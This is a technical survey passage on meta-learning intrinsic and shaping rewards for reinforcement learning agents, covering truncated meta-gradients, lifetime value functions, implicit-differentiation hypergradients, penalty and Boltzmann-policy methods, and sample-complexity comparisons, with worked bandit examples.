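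The two-armed bandit from the previous section shows the effect of a longer window. With p = 0.5 and both intrinsic rewards at 0, each update adds 0.25 to the derivative of θ with respect to arm 1's intrinsic reward, so the derivative is 0.25 after one update and 1.25 after five. The meta-gradient at the final policy grows in the same proportion, from 0.0625 to 0.3125, because a small increase in that reward would have pushed the policy in the same direction five times.

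Differentiating through a whole lifetime would account for the reward function's effect on every update, but lifetimes are too long for this. In the largest of the four test domains, an agent could make about 31,000 updates in one lifetime. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat θ as a constant at the start of each window, so ∇η θ begins at zero and accumulates over only five updates.

### Estimating the rest of the lifetime

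In the domain with the shortest lifetimes, five updates also cover only 20 steps, or two episodes if the agent uses all ten steps allowed in each. An agent might spend one of those episodes learning how much reward an object gives and benefit from that knowledge for the next forty episodes. If the outer loop counted only the rewards from those five updates, its objective would reflect most of the reward the agent gave up to explore but little of what it gained later.

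The lifetime value function, written V, supplies the missing part. It is a recurrent network with the same inputs as the reward function, and it predicts the extrinsic return still to come in the lifetime. The outer loop bootstraps from V after n observed rewards:

Gₜˡⁱᶠᵉ ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(τₜ₊ₙ)

Here τₜ₊ₙ is the lifetime history up to step t + n. To train V, the program moves the earlier prediction V(τₜ) towards this estimate. Unlike an ordinary value function, V makes predictions that extend beyond the current episode. It also needs the history as input, because the grid looks the same at the start of every episode, but the rest of the lifetime is worth more to an agent that has just discovered a reward of 0.9 than to one that has found nothing.

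The lifetime value function only partly compensates for truncation. It estimates rewards outside the window, but it does not trace the effect of η through updates beyond it. If a change in the reward would improve the policy only gradually, over hundreds of updates, the outer loop still measures its effect through only five updates at a time.

### Finding a hidden goal

Zheng and colleagues trained a reward function in each of four grid worlds and then used it to train new agents. They compared these agents with others that learned from the extrinsic reward, some maximising episode return and some maximising lifetime return. Other comparison agents received one of two exploration bonuses on top of the extrinsic reward. One bonus depended on how often the agent had visited a state. The other, called ICM, is a form of curiosity based on a model that infers which action led from one state to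 the next. The learning curves average 30 random seeds.

None of these alternatives carries anything from one lifetime to the next, whereas the learned reward function had been trained over many lifetimes on similar tasks. The comparison can therefore show that the reward function stores useful knowledge, but a designer with a single task to solve would also have to account for the training needed to acquire that knowledge.

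The first domain, Empty Rooms, has four connected rooms and a goal the agent cannot see. The goal stays in the same cell throughout a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves to a random cell for the next lifetime. Every episode starts in the centre of the top-left room and ends when the agent reaches the goal or takes 100 steps.

Agents with the learned reward did better than agents trained on the extrinsic reward and agents with the visit-count bonus. Zheng and colleagues plotted where agents went during their first 3,000 steps. The learned reward encouraged an agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return there and stop exploring. Both hand-designed bonuses also encouraged exploration, but they kept doing so after the agent had found the goal, which made it harder for the agent to return there.

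The reward network learned to prefer novelty because any unvisited cell might contain the goal. This preference disappeared after the agent found the goal because each lifetime had only one. A visit-count bonus also rewards exploring new cells, but it doesn't account for there being only one goal.

### Trying an object that is probably worse

Random ABC is a 5 × 5 room containing three objects, A, B and C. An episode ends when the agent reaches one of them or has taken ten steps. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws a reward for each object and keeps it fixed for all 50 episodes. The reward for A is between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. B is never worth visiting. C is a safe choice, while A is worth less than C on average but sometimes much more.

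A short calculation, ignoring discounting, shows what exploration is worth here. An agent that always chooses C earns 0.25 per episode on average, or 12.5 over the lifetime. Suppose instead that the agent tries A in the first episode and C in the second, then keeps to the better one. The first episode earns 0 on average and the second earns 0.25. For the other 48, we need the average value of the better object:

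E[max(A, C)] = ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.75 + ¼ × 0.333 ≈ 0.396

Half the time A is negative, so the agent settles on C and earns 0.25 on average. A quarter of the time A is above 0.5, higher than C can be, and the agent earns 0.75 on average. In the remaining quarter both rewards lie between 0 and 0.5, and the larger of the two averages 0.333. The lifetime total is about 0.25 + 48 × 0.396 = 19.25, over 50% more than the safe choice earns. An agent that knew the best object from the start would earn 19.8, so the agent loses little reward by exploring first.

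In the first episode, however, trying A earns 0.25 less than choosing C. Each episode from the third onwards makes up about 0.146 of that loss, so the plan comes out ahead only in lifetimes of four episodes or more. An agent that skips C whenever A turns out well enough is already ahead at three episodes, with about 0.78 against 0.75. An objective that scores each episode separately therefore discourages the first try of A, even though that try adds almost 7 points over a full lifetime.

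The actual outer loop discounted extrinsic rewards by 0.99 per step, so later episodes count for less. Exploration is still worthwhile, because even if every episode took the full ten steps, the discounted gain would be about 1.2, compared with an initial loss of 0.25.

As an upper bound, Zheng and colleagues used the same plan of trying A, then C, then keeping to the better one. The plan controls the agent's choices directly, so it does not have to teach a random policy to walk to an object. Agents trained on the learned intrinsic reward came close to this bound. In one lifetime they examined, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The intrinsic reward favoured A in the first episode, whichever of A and C the agent had not yet tried in the second, and A from the third onwards. It discouraged B throughout, so agents did not have to discover that B was bad.

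The policy could not have carried out this plan by itself, because it has no record of which objects the agent has tried. The reward network stores that record and changes the rewards accordingly, and updates based on those rewards then change the policy's behavior.

### Keys, boxes and a predictable change

Key-Box replaces the three objects with boxes that have the same reward distributions, and the agent must pick up a key before it can open any of them. The key gives no extrinsic reward. The agent, key and boxes start each episode in random positions, which gives more than 3 billion possible states, so visiting every one is impractical. A lifetime lasts 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps each.

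Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best exploration strategy. Agents need a key in every lifetime, so the reward function could learn this once and then reward each new agent for the intermediate step of getting it. A designer who knew about the key could have written such a reward by hand, but the outer loop found it using only the boxes' extrinsic rewards.

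In the last domain, Non-stationary ABC, A is worth either 1 or −1, C is worth the opposite, and B is always worth −0.5. The values of A and C swap every 250 episodes in a lifetime of 1,000 episodes. Agents with the learned reward recovered quickly after each swap, while the other agents took longer.

Zheng and colleagues found that a few episodes before the swap at episode 500, the intrinsic reward turned negative for the behaviour that was still earning the highest extrinsic reward. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted quickly when the swap came.

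This helps because, as in the bandit example, a nearly certain policy responds very little to a new reward. An agent that has settled on A will keep choosing it for some time after it has become the worst object. Making the policy less certain before the swap loses a little extrinsic reward at first but prevents a larger loss afterwards. The extrinsic reward cannot cause this change, since it keeps reinforcing the choice of A until the swap. The learned reward could cause it because the swaps came at the same episodes in every lifetime and the network's memory let it track time. The experiment does not test changes at unpredictable times.

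### Removing the history and the lifetime objective

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zheng and colleagues trained reward functions that had no memory and received only the current step as input. Performance fell substantially. Without memory, the reward cannot depend on whether the agent has already searched a cell in Empty Rooms, or whether it has already tried A in Random ABC.

They also kept the memory but replaced lifetime return with episode return in the outer objective. The lifetime objective did better in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC. In all three, an agent may have to accept a low return in one episode to learn how much reward an object gives, and the calculation for Random ABC shows how an episodic objective penalises that. They did not report the same benefit in Empty Rooms. Searching for the goal there sacrifices no reward, because an episode earns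 nothing unless the agent reaches the goal, and a successful search is rewarded in the same episode.

Later research on agents with their own memory also suggests that history matters, but that agents don't always need a long-term objective. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), transformer agents learned to explore bandits and grid worlds without any exploration bonus. On a three-armed bandit, they collected more reward than two standard exploration methods. They tried different arms at first and switched less later, even when training gave no weight to rewards in future episodes. Performance dropped sharply when each task had fewer pulls or the agent had a shorter memory.

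These agents chose actions directly, so the result may not apply to learned rewards. The choice in Random ABC is also harder than in a bandit whose arms look equally good at the start, where an agent gives up no expected reward by trying any arm first. In Random ABC, C is better than A on average, so an agent trained only for the current episode has a reason to avoid A. A lifetime objective seems most useful when an agent must give up immediate reward to gain information.

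### Larger tasks and longer lifetimes

All four domains are small grid worlds, and Zheng and colleagues designed each one to require a particular kind of knowledge. They called the experiments proofs of concept. The results show that a reward function can store an exploration strategy and that a meta-gradient can find it, but not whether the method works when the agent has to learn from complicated images or control a body.

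Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, applied the idea to a simulated robot arm but changed how the outer loop learns. Their reward function is also a recurrent network that takes the lifetime history as input, but they treat it as an agent whose actions are the rewards. They train it with PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, to increase the extrinsic return over the lifetime. The outer loop never differentiates through a policy update, so the inner loop can use any learning algorithm. They acknowledged that a meta-gradient may give a less noisy signal, because it uses the known relationship between the reward and the update.

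Each agent began with a random policy and had 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn a task such as pressing a button or closing a door. The outer loop had access to detailed, hand-designed rewards during training, but the finished reward function received only a sparse signal of success or failure when new agents learned from it. On new positions of a familiar object, agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents trained on the detailed rewards, while agents trained on the sparse signal made little or no progress. Agents with the learned reward succeeded considerably less often on five kinds of task that had not appeared in training, but they still improved on their random starting policies.

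These experiments used three seeds for the learned rewards, and the lifetimes were shorter than in Key-Box, where they could last up to 500,000 steps. The robot-arm results therefore extend lifetime-trained rewards to harder control problems, but not to longer lifetimes.

Meta-gradients have since worked over much longer lifetimes, but for learning the rule that updates the agent rather than a reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) learned such a rule using only toy environments, and the rule also trained agents on Atari games. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) used a large population of agents to learn a rule called DiscoRL, first on 57 Atari games and then on a wider set of environments. DiscoRL matched or outperformed leading hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks, including environments it was not trained on. *GREMLIN*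 (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the agents lived for between 20 million and 200 million steps.

DiscoRL leaves the reward unchanged and replaces the loss function, the formula that turns rewards and predictions into changes in the agent's weights, with a learned one. It shows that an outer loop can use meta-gradients on far larger problems than Key-Box. A learned reward function might not benefit as much from the same scale, because a loss function can alter parts of learning that a reward cannot.

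Gaspard repeated the DiscoRL procedure with a much smaller budget, using 16 games generated by random neural networks. In the only training run, new agents trained with the learned rule did better than agents trained with an untrained rule on all 26 test games. DQN, a standard algorithm from the previous decade, scored higher than the learned rule on most of the test games, including all six designed by people. Gaspard suggests that this gap could come from too little training, too narrow a range of tasks, or both. The generated games gave a reward at every step and ended after 128 steps, so they may have included few problems that require long-term planning.

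The choice of training tasks also matters for rewards. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a gradient-free search for a reward function with only twelve parameters in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The search scored each candidate by training agents with PPO for about 2 million steps and averaging their success rate over the whole run, so, like lifetime return, the score favoured rewards that made agents learn quickly. On a task outside the search, the selected reward outperformed both the extrinsic reward alone and a novelty bonus. But agents trained with it solved that task in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents trained with a reward designed by hand to handle keys and locked doors solved it in all 20.

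Metoyer then gave agents an action that had not existed during the search. The selected reward function rewarded agents for reducing a set of internal "needs", and the new action reduced all of them to zero with no downside. Average success over training on one of the original tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the level of agents with no intrinsic reward. An outer loop can penalise a loophole only if agents find it during some of the lifetimes used for training, however long those lifetimes are.

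Searching over complete training runs avoids truncation but loses the meta-gradient's detailed information about how to change each parameter. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) takes the same approach, using a language model to write reward programs. The outer loop trains an agent on each program, scores the result and makes the language model more likely to write programs that scored well. It needs no derivative of the agent's training, so the inner loop can run to completion and the reward can be ordinary code. The paper contrasts this with meta-gradients, which require a reward with continuous parameters and a short, differentiable inner update.

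## Differentiating at the trained policy instead of through the updates

Computing the meta-gradient means differentiating through an agent's training one update at a time, which in practice limits it to a few updates. If training has converged, the gradient no longer depends on the path training took. At the trained policy, no small change to θ would improve the return on the learned reward. After a small change to η, training would converge to a nearby policy with the same property, and this condition alone determines how far the policy moves. The gradient derived from this condition is called the hypergradient.

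### The implicit function theorem

Let J(θ, η) be the inner objective, typically the expected return on the learned reward. At the trained policy θ*(η), its slope with respect to θ is zero:

∇θ J(θ*(η), η) = 0

This holds for every η, so the derivative of the left side with respect to η is also zero. A change in η affects the slope directly, through the reward, and indirectly, through θ*. The two effects must cancel:

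∇²θθ J · ∂θ*/∂η + ∇²θη J = 0

The matrix ∇²θθ J is the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of J for every pair of policy parameters. The mixed second derivative ∇²θη J describes how the slope changes when the reward does. Rearranging gives the policy's response:

∂θ*/∂η = −[∇²θθ J]⁻¹ ∇²θη J

A change in the reward tilts the surface that training climbs, and θ moves until it reaches level ground again. It moves a long way if the surface is nearly flat around the optimum and only a little if the surface curves sharply. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient of the outer objective F:

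dF/dη = ∂F/∂η + (∂θ*/∂η)ᵀ ∇θ F

The first term matters only if F depends on the reward function directly as well as on the policy.

Unrolled differentiation leads to the same formula. In the recursion for several updates, each update adds α[∂g/∂η + (∂g/∂θ)∇η θ] to the derivative of θ with respect to η, where g is the slope ∇θ J. If training converges, this derivative eventually stops changing, so the term in brackets must be zero, which is the equation above.

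A program can avoid computing the inverse Hessian by solving the linear system ∇²θθ J · v = ∇θ F for a single vector v, then multiplying v by the mixed derivative. The conjugate gradient method solves this system using only Hessian-vector products, and the same v can be used for all the reward parameters. Unlike unrolled differentiation, this approach doesn't require storing the training run.

The hypergradient doesn't reflect how quickly an agent learns from a reward, because it depends only on the final policy. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) proposes reward shaping as one application of its methods. The stated aim of the shaping is more efficient learning, but the paper's formula scores a reward by the extrinsic return of the best policy for that reward, and no learned reward can beat the extrinsic reward on this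 measure. The hypergradient is therefore better suited to outer objectives other than extrinsic return, such as agreement with human preferences or the likelihood of a dataset.

### Where reinforcement learning breaks the conditions

The formula holds only if training comes close to a stationary point, the Hessian there is invertible, and the solution is locally unique. The two-armed bandit used earlier does not meet these conditions.

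The policy's expected intrinsic reward has a slope of p(1 − p)(η₁ − η₂) with respect to θ, the log-odds of choosing arm 1. If η₁ is larger than η₂, this slope is positive at every finite θ, so training keeps increasing θ and never reaches a stationary point. The best policy is then to choose arm 1 every time, and this stays the best policy until η₁ falls below η₂, when it switches to arm 2. The derivative of the best policy with respect to the rewards is therefore zero on either side of the switch and doesn't exist at the switch. If the two rewards are equal, every θ is a stationary point and the Hessian is zero.

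A bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, removes the difficulty. Let λ be the weight on entropy (rather than on the intrinsic reward, as in LIRPG). The slope becomes

p(1 − p)(η₁ − η₂ − λθ)

and training settles at θ* = (η₁ − η₂)/λ. The policy now responds smoothly to the rewards, and the derivative of θ* with respect to η₁ is 1/λ. With both rewards at 0 and λ = 1, the hypergradient of extrinsic return is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

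In the same example, a short truncation window can miss much of the derivative. With a step size of 1, the derivative of θ with respect to η₁ is 0.25 after one update and 0.76 after five, and it converges to 1. If λ is 0.1, the limit is 10, but the derivative is only 1.19 after five updates. A weaker entropy bonus makes the trained policy more sensitive to the reward but slower to respond to it.

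For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Shen and colleagues prove that this kind of regularisation always leaves a single best policy, but more than one θ may produce it. If the bandit's policy had a separate score for each arm, raising both scores equally would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the Hessian would have no inverse. Neural networks also have many ways to change their parameters without changing the policy.

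The return is also non-convex in θ, so gradient-based training can stop at different stationary points, and a small change in the reward might change which one it reaches. Shen and colleagues conclude that methods based on the implicit formula, which usually assume a strongly convex inner problem, don't apply to reinforcement learning. PARL, a 2024 method for learning from preferences, still uses the formula by assuming that the inner problem has a unique solution.

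### A one-dimensional example

The formula is easiest to check in a problem with an exact solution. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, learn a reward for training a model that predicts data. The model observes an input and outputs a random prediction ŷ, and its reward depends on how far ŷ is from the true value y:

r(ŷ, y) = −U(ŷ − y)²

The weight U is the reward parameter η. The inner loop trains the model on this reward plus λ times the model's entropy, and the outer objective is the log-likelihood that the trained model assigns to the data.

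Suppose the data have variance 4, and the model has already learned the correct mean, so only its own variance b remains to be trained. The expected squared distance between the prediction and the true value is b + 4, and the inner objective is:

J(b, U) = −U(b + 4) + (λ/2) log(2πeb)

A larger b lowers reward but increases entropy. The slope with respect to b is −U + λ/(2b), which is zero at b = λ/(2U). With λ = 2 and U = 1, training settles at b = 1, a variance much too small for data whose variance is 4.

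The second derivative of J with respect to b is −λ/(2b²) = −1, and the mixed derivative is also −1. The implicit formula gives ∂b/∂U = −(−1)⁻¹ × (−1) = −1. Differentiating the solution b = λ/(2U) directly gives the same answer.

The average log-likelihood of the data is −½ log(2πb) − 2/b. Its derivative with respect to b is −1/(2b) + 2/b², which equals 1.5 at b = 1. The hypergradient is therefore 1.5 × (−1) = −1.5, so the outer loop lowers U. The hypergradient reaches zero at U = 0.25, where the model's variance matches the data's variance of 4.

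The formula does not check whether b has converged, so the calculation goes wrong if the inner loop stops too early. Suppose the model starts with a large variance and training stops at b = 5 instead of converging to b = 1. At that point the formula gives ∂b/∂U = −25, and the derivative of the log-likelihood is −0.02. Their product is +0.5, so the outer loop would raise U, away from its optimum.

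With several output dimensions, U becomes a matrix, and Benechehab and colleagues prove that its best value is (λ/2)Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the noise in the data. The reward should therefore penalise errors less in directions where the data are noisier. If the model has one variance for all dimensions, only the sum of the diagonal entries of U affects that variance, so many matrices work equally well.

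### Testing the learned weight

The first experiments used artificial data and a neural network that output a mean and a variance. With the optimal U from the proof, Benechehab and colleagues found that reward-based training reached almost exactly the same likelihood as ordinary likelihood training, and matched the data's mean and variance sooner. With U fixed at the identity matrix, which gives plain squared distance, the variance shrank to zero for some values of λ and training became unstable.

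They then learned a single weight, initialized at 1, by implicit differentiation. The outer loop ran for 100 steps, with 50 inner updates per step, and used conjugate gradients to solve the linear system. The weight settled close to the theoretical optimum. The method can therefore work with a neural network, although this test had only one reward parameter and a known answer.

In a test on two classification datasets, the learned reward raised accuracy over likelihood training from 79.8% to 82.0% on credit defaults and from 48.6% to 52.4% on poker hands. Plain squared distance did worse than either method on both datasets. However, these results don't test the hypergradient, because the weights came from the formula for U, with the covariance of the labels in place of Σ.

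The last experiment used implicit differentiation again, with a model that predicted HalfCheetah's next state from its current state and action. The data were three sets of recordings, each collected with a different policy. The table shows the range of results across the three sets. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training signal | Negative log-likelihood | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
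| Likelihood | 0.47–0.73 | 4.25–5.39 |
| Reward with plain squared distance | 4.20–7.96 | 1.74–2.41 |
| Reward with U from the covariance formula | 2.67–2.90 | 1.98–2.74 |
| Reward with U from implicit differentiation | 2.08–2.32 | 1.76–2.31 |

Implicit differentiation found a reward that scored better on the outer objective than either alternative, but training directly on that objective scored far better. The learned reward's advantage in squared error comes mostly from rewarding small squared distances at all, since the plain version was almost as accurate. Benechehab and colleagues did not train policies with these models, so the results don't show whether better predictions lead to higher return.

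All of these problems consist of single predictions, so the model's output never affects which input comes next, whereas an agent's actions determine the states it will face. The experiments therefore test the implicit formula without one of the main complications of reinforcement learning.

### Replacing the Hessian with a penalty

Shen and colleagues avoid the Hessian by turning the two nested problems into one. They let θ vary freely but charge it for falling short of the best policy under the current reward. With F as something to maximise, the combined objective is:

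F(θ, η) − (1/σ)[maxθ′ J(θ′, η) − J(θ, η)]

The bracket is zero if θ is the best policy for the learned reward and positive otherwise. A small σ makes the penalty large, so the solution stays close to that of the nested problem. If F is bounded, a penalty weight 1/σ proportional to 1/δ is enough to bring the policy's return on the learned reward within δ of the best possible.

The maximum inside the bracket also depends on η. At the maximum, a small change in θ′ has no first-order effect on J, so the derivative with respect to η includes only the direct effect of the reward. For any fixed policy, this direct effect is the expected discounted sum of ∇η r(s, a; η) along its path. The program can estimate the sum by averaging over runs of the policy, without computing second derivatives.

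Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, use the penalty as follows for each update of η:

1. The inner loop trains one policy, θ*, on the learned reward alone.

2. It trains a second policy, θσ, to maximise J + σF, which is the learned reward with a small push towards the outer objective.

3. The program runs both policies and estimates ∇η J for each.

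4. The outer loop moves η in the direction ∇η F(θσ, η) + [∇η J(θσ, η) − ∇η J(θ*, η)]/σ.

The last step raises the reward for whatever the second policy does more often than the first does. For example, if a slight push towards the outer objective makes an agent open more doors, the reward for opening doors increases.

In the bandit with an entropy weight of 1 and both intrinsic rewards at 0, the policy at θ* chooses arm 1 half the time. With σ = 1, the second policy chooses it 73.1% of the time, and step 4 gives a gradient of 0.231 for arm 1's reward. With σ = 0.1, the gradient is 0.2498, almost exactly the true hypergradient of 0.25. The smaller σ is more accurate, but dividing by 0.1 multiplies the noise in the difference between the two policies' estimates by 10. Estimating the gradient to within about 0.025 (one standard error) takes around 700 pulls from each policy when σ = 1 and around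 80,000 when σ = 0.1. The choice of σ therefore largely determines how much data the method needs.

The algorithm of Shen and colleagues trains only θ* close to convergence at each iteration and gives the other policy a single gradient step alongside η. They also propose a second penalty, based on Q-values, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities fall short of the best ones in each state, assuming the agent behaves optimally afterwards. With regularisation, this penalty is strongly convex in the policy even though the return is not, and a smaller penalty weight, proportional to 1/√δ, is enough. However, using this penalty requires estimating the optimal Q-values.

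Both sets of guarantees rely on some condition that stops the inner loop from getting stuck. Gaur and colleagues assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition:

½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ μ(f(θ) − f*)

Here f is a loss to minimise, f* is its lowest value and μ is a positive constant. The condition allows non-convex losses but requires a steep slope wherever the loss is far above its minimum. They apply it to the combined objective for the second policy, for every sufficiently small σ.

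Shen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, the discounted return does not satisfy this condition with one constant μ for all policies. In the bandit, the slope approaches zero as the agent settles on the wrong arm, so no positive μ works everywhere. Gaur and colleagues exclude such extreme policies by requiring every action's probability to stay above a minimum. This helps in a bandit but doesn't establish the PL condition for tasks with many steps. Shen and colleagues instead prove a weaker property for finite tasks, in which the policy is a table of action probabilities.

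### The Boltzmann policy

Entropy regularisation offers another way to avoid the Hessian, because it gives the best policy an explicit formula. If Q* and V* are the optimal values of actions and states, including the entropy bonus, the best policy is the Boltzmann policy:

π*(a | s) = exp([Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]/λ)

Better actions are more likely, and λ controls how strongly the policy prefers them. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how the policy responds to the reward:

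∇η log π*(a | s) = [∇η Q*(s, a) − ∇η V*(s)]/λ

The derivative of Q* is the expected discounted sum of ∇η r after taking action a in state s and following the best policy from then on. The derivative of V* is the same sum with the first action also drawn from the policy. A change in the reward therefore makes an action more likely if it raises Q* for that action by more than it raises Q* on average over the policy's actions.

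In the bandit with λ = 1 and p = 0.5, a small increase in arm 1's reward raises the log-probability of choosing it at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying this rate by the probability of choosing arm 1 (0.5) and by its extrinsic reward (1) gives 0.25, the hypergradient found earlier.

PGRD used a similar idea in 2010. It turned a planner's scores into action probabilities and differentiated the scores. The newer methods replace the planner's limited lookahead with the values of a trained policy. Thoma and colleagues (2024) and Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) developed such methods for tasks with finitely many states and actions. In such tasks, a table can hold a separate probability for every action in every state, so the policy can match the Boltzmann formula exactly.

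A neural network may not be able to match the Boltzmann policy. If it can't, the trained policy's value is lower than the Boltzmann value by λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. With a table, the program can compute the derivatives one step at a time, but this extra term prevents it from doing so with a neural network.

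Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, replace the awkward derivatives with two surrogate value functions:

W(s, a) = ∇η r(s, a; η) + γ E[U(s′)]

U(s) = E[W(s, a)], with a drawn from the Boltzmann policy

(This U is unrelated to the weight in the one-dimensional example.) W and U are ordinary value functions with the gradient of the reward in place of the reward. The agent can therefore learn them from experience with a method much like Q-learning, and (W − U)/λ replaces ∇η log π* in the hypergradient. Since the Boltzmann policy is unavailable, the program samples actions from the trained policy when it learns W and U.

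Because ∇η r has one component for each reward parameter, W and U do too. A direct implementation for a reward network with 130,000 parameters would need value functions with 130,000 outputs. The method avoids the Hessian, but this part of the calculation still grows with the size of the reward network.

The surrogates are accurate only if the policy class nearly contains the Boltzmann policy. Saxena and colleagues assume that the log-probabilities of the trained policy and the Boltzmann policy differ by at most ε_kl on average, and that their derivatives with respect to η differ by at most ε_fd. The error in the hypergradient is then proportional to ε_kl + ε_fd. More data cannot reduce this error, but a more flexible policy network might.

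The assumption about derivatives is the more demanding of the two, because policies can have nearly equal probabilities for the current reward and still respond differently when the reward changes. The hypergradient is supposed to measure this response, so the assumption already includes much of what the method needs to get right.

Saxena and colleagues also assume that the inner objective satisfies the PL condition and that the Hessian is invertible at the solution that training reaches. Their algorithm, AHO (approximate hypergradient optimisation), never computes the Hessian, but the proof requires the inverse to exist so that the policy responds smoothly. These assumptions allow the inner problem to have several separate solutions, so they are weaker than PARL's assumption of a unique one. They still rule out a continuous range of equally good solutions, which neural networks with redundant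 parameters often have.

### How much data the methods need

The theoretical results give the number of outer updates or samples an algorithm needs to bring the average squared size of the hypergradient below ε. Saxena and colleagues compare seven methods, including an early one by Hong and colleagues (2023) that changes the outer parameters more slowly than the inner ones. The table follows their comparison and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A dash means their comparison lists no sample bound.

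| Method | States and actions | Avoids the Hessian | Outer updates | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Finite | No | ε^−2.5 | – |
| PARL | Continuous | No | ε^−1 | – |
| Thoma and colleagues | Finite | Yes | ε^−2 | – |
| Yang, Gao and Yuan | Finite | Yes | ε^−1.5 | ε^−3.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | Finite | Yes | ε^−1 | – |
| Gaur and colleagues | Continuous | Yes | ε^−1 | ε^−3 |
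| Saxena and colleagues | Continuous | Yes | ε^−1 | ε^−2 |

Some entries need caveats. Gaur and colleagues list PARL as a method for finite tasks, not continuous ones. Shen and colleagues' bound also grows with the penalty weight. A more accurate inner solution requires a larger weight, so their method may need many more than ε^−1 updates when both levels must be accurate.

The improvement from ε^−3 to ε^−2 comes from removing σ. In the penalty method, the squared error from using a nonzero σ is proportional to σ², and the squared sampling error is proportional to 1/(σ²n) with n samples per update. To reduce both to ε, σ² must be about ε and n about 1/ε². With 1/ε outer updates, the total is 1/ε³ samples. AHO doesn't divide by a small σ, so it needs only 1/ε samples per update, for a total of 1/ε². Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the penalty method's bound by 1,000 and AHO's by 100.

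These are upper bounds that hold under different assumptions, and each has an unknown constant factor, so a method with a better exponent can still need more data to reach the accuracy an engineer wants. The bounds for both methods also include some error that doesn't shrink with ε, because a neural network can only approximate the Q-values. AHO has additional error from its approximation to the Boltzmann policy.

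A very small hypergradient doesn't guarantee a good reward function. In the bandit with λ = 1, suppose the intrinsic rewards lead the agent to choose the wrong arm 99% of the time. The hypergradient's squared size is then about 0.0002, so the outer loop would meet a target of ε = 0.001 while the agent earned almost nothing. The theorems show that an algorithm approaches a point where the outer objective is nearly flat, which can be far from the best point.

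Saxena and colleagues tested AHO on two simulated bodies, one learning to walk and the other to run. The outer objective was agreement with preferences between short clips of behaviour. A program supplied these preferences by choosing the clip with the higher true return. Each run used 500 comparisons and 500,000 environment steps. Across five random seeds, AHO achieved a higher average return on both tasks than the penalty method of Gaur and colleagues.

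Saxena and colleagues interpret this as support for their better sample bound. A higher learning curve is consistent with the bound, but confirming the bound's exponent would require measuring how the amount of data needed grows as the target accuracy becomes stricter. The training schedule also differed from the theorem's. In the theorem, a series of policy updates precedes every change to the reward. In the experiments, the reward network was updated up to 200 times in each feedback session, and sessions were 20,000 environment steps apart.

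The entropy weight in AHO's reward update was 100, so the program divided the term for the policy's response by 100. The rest of the update was the ordinary gradient for fitting the reward to the preferences. The only baseline was the penalty method, so the experiment can't separate the hypergradient's contribution from that of the ordinary fitting. A run without the policy-response term would have separated them.

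## Adjusting hand-designed rewards with an outer loop

Designers can often write down an extra reward that they think might help an agent, such as one for a robot using little force. This helper reward, f(s, a), may be wrong in some or all states. An outer loop can start from it and learn how much weight to give it, instead of learning an intrinsic reward from scratch.

### A learned weight for each state and action

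Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply the helper reward by a learned weight z and add the result to the extrinsic reward:

r(s, a; η) = rᵉˣ(s, a) + z(s, a; η) f(s, a)

A weight of 1 leaves the helper reward as the designer wrote it, a weight of 0 switches it off, and a negative weight reverses its sign. The inner loop trains θ on the sum of the extrinsic reward and the weighted helper reward, while the outer loop maximizes extrinsic return alone. Hu and colleagues tried three ways of approximating the gradient of this outer objective.

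Explicit mapping gives the policy the current weights as an extra input. The program can then differentiate the policy with respect to the weights directly, without differentiating through a policy update. This option requires the least computation, but η may end up acting as part of the policy, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues.

Meta-gradient learning differentiates through one policy update, as LIRPG does. Incremental meta-gradient learning also accounts for earlier updates by keeping a running derivative of θ with respect to η that it never resets. This requires second derivatives of the policy. Hu and colleagues say the computation grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters, and suggest approximating or dropping the second-derivative term.

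In both meta-gradient versions, the helper reward scales the gradient for its own weight. For example, in the two-armed bandit at p = 0.5, the helper reward might be −0.1 for the better arm and 0 for the other, with both weights at 1. The meta-gradient for the better arm's weight is then about −0.006, so the outer loop lowers that weight. Once the weight is negative, the weighted helper reward favours the better arm. The other arm's weight has a gradient of 0, because a helper reward of 0 stays 0 under any weight.

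*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) objects that this approach needs a useful helper reward to begin with, and proposes a second agent that builds one from scratch. The objection is right about states where f is 0, but in other states a wrong helper reward can still be useful if it is wrong consistently.

### Tests with harmful helper rewards

Hu and colleagues tested this on cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. The extrinsic reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise, and the score was the number of steps the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 200. Plain PPO scored about 180 when the agent could choose any force and 170 when it had a few fixed choices. Adding a good helper reward, 0.1 for pushes that reduced the pole's angle, raised the fixed-choice score to almost 200.

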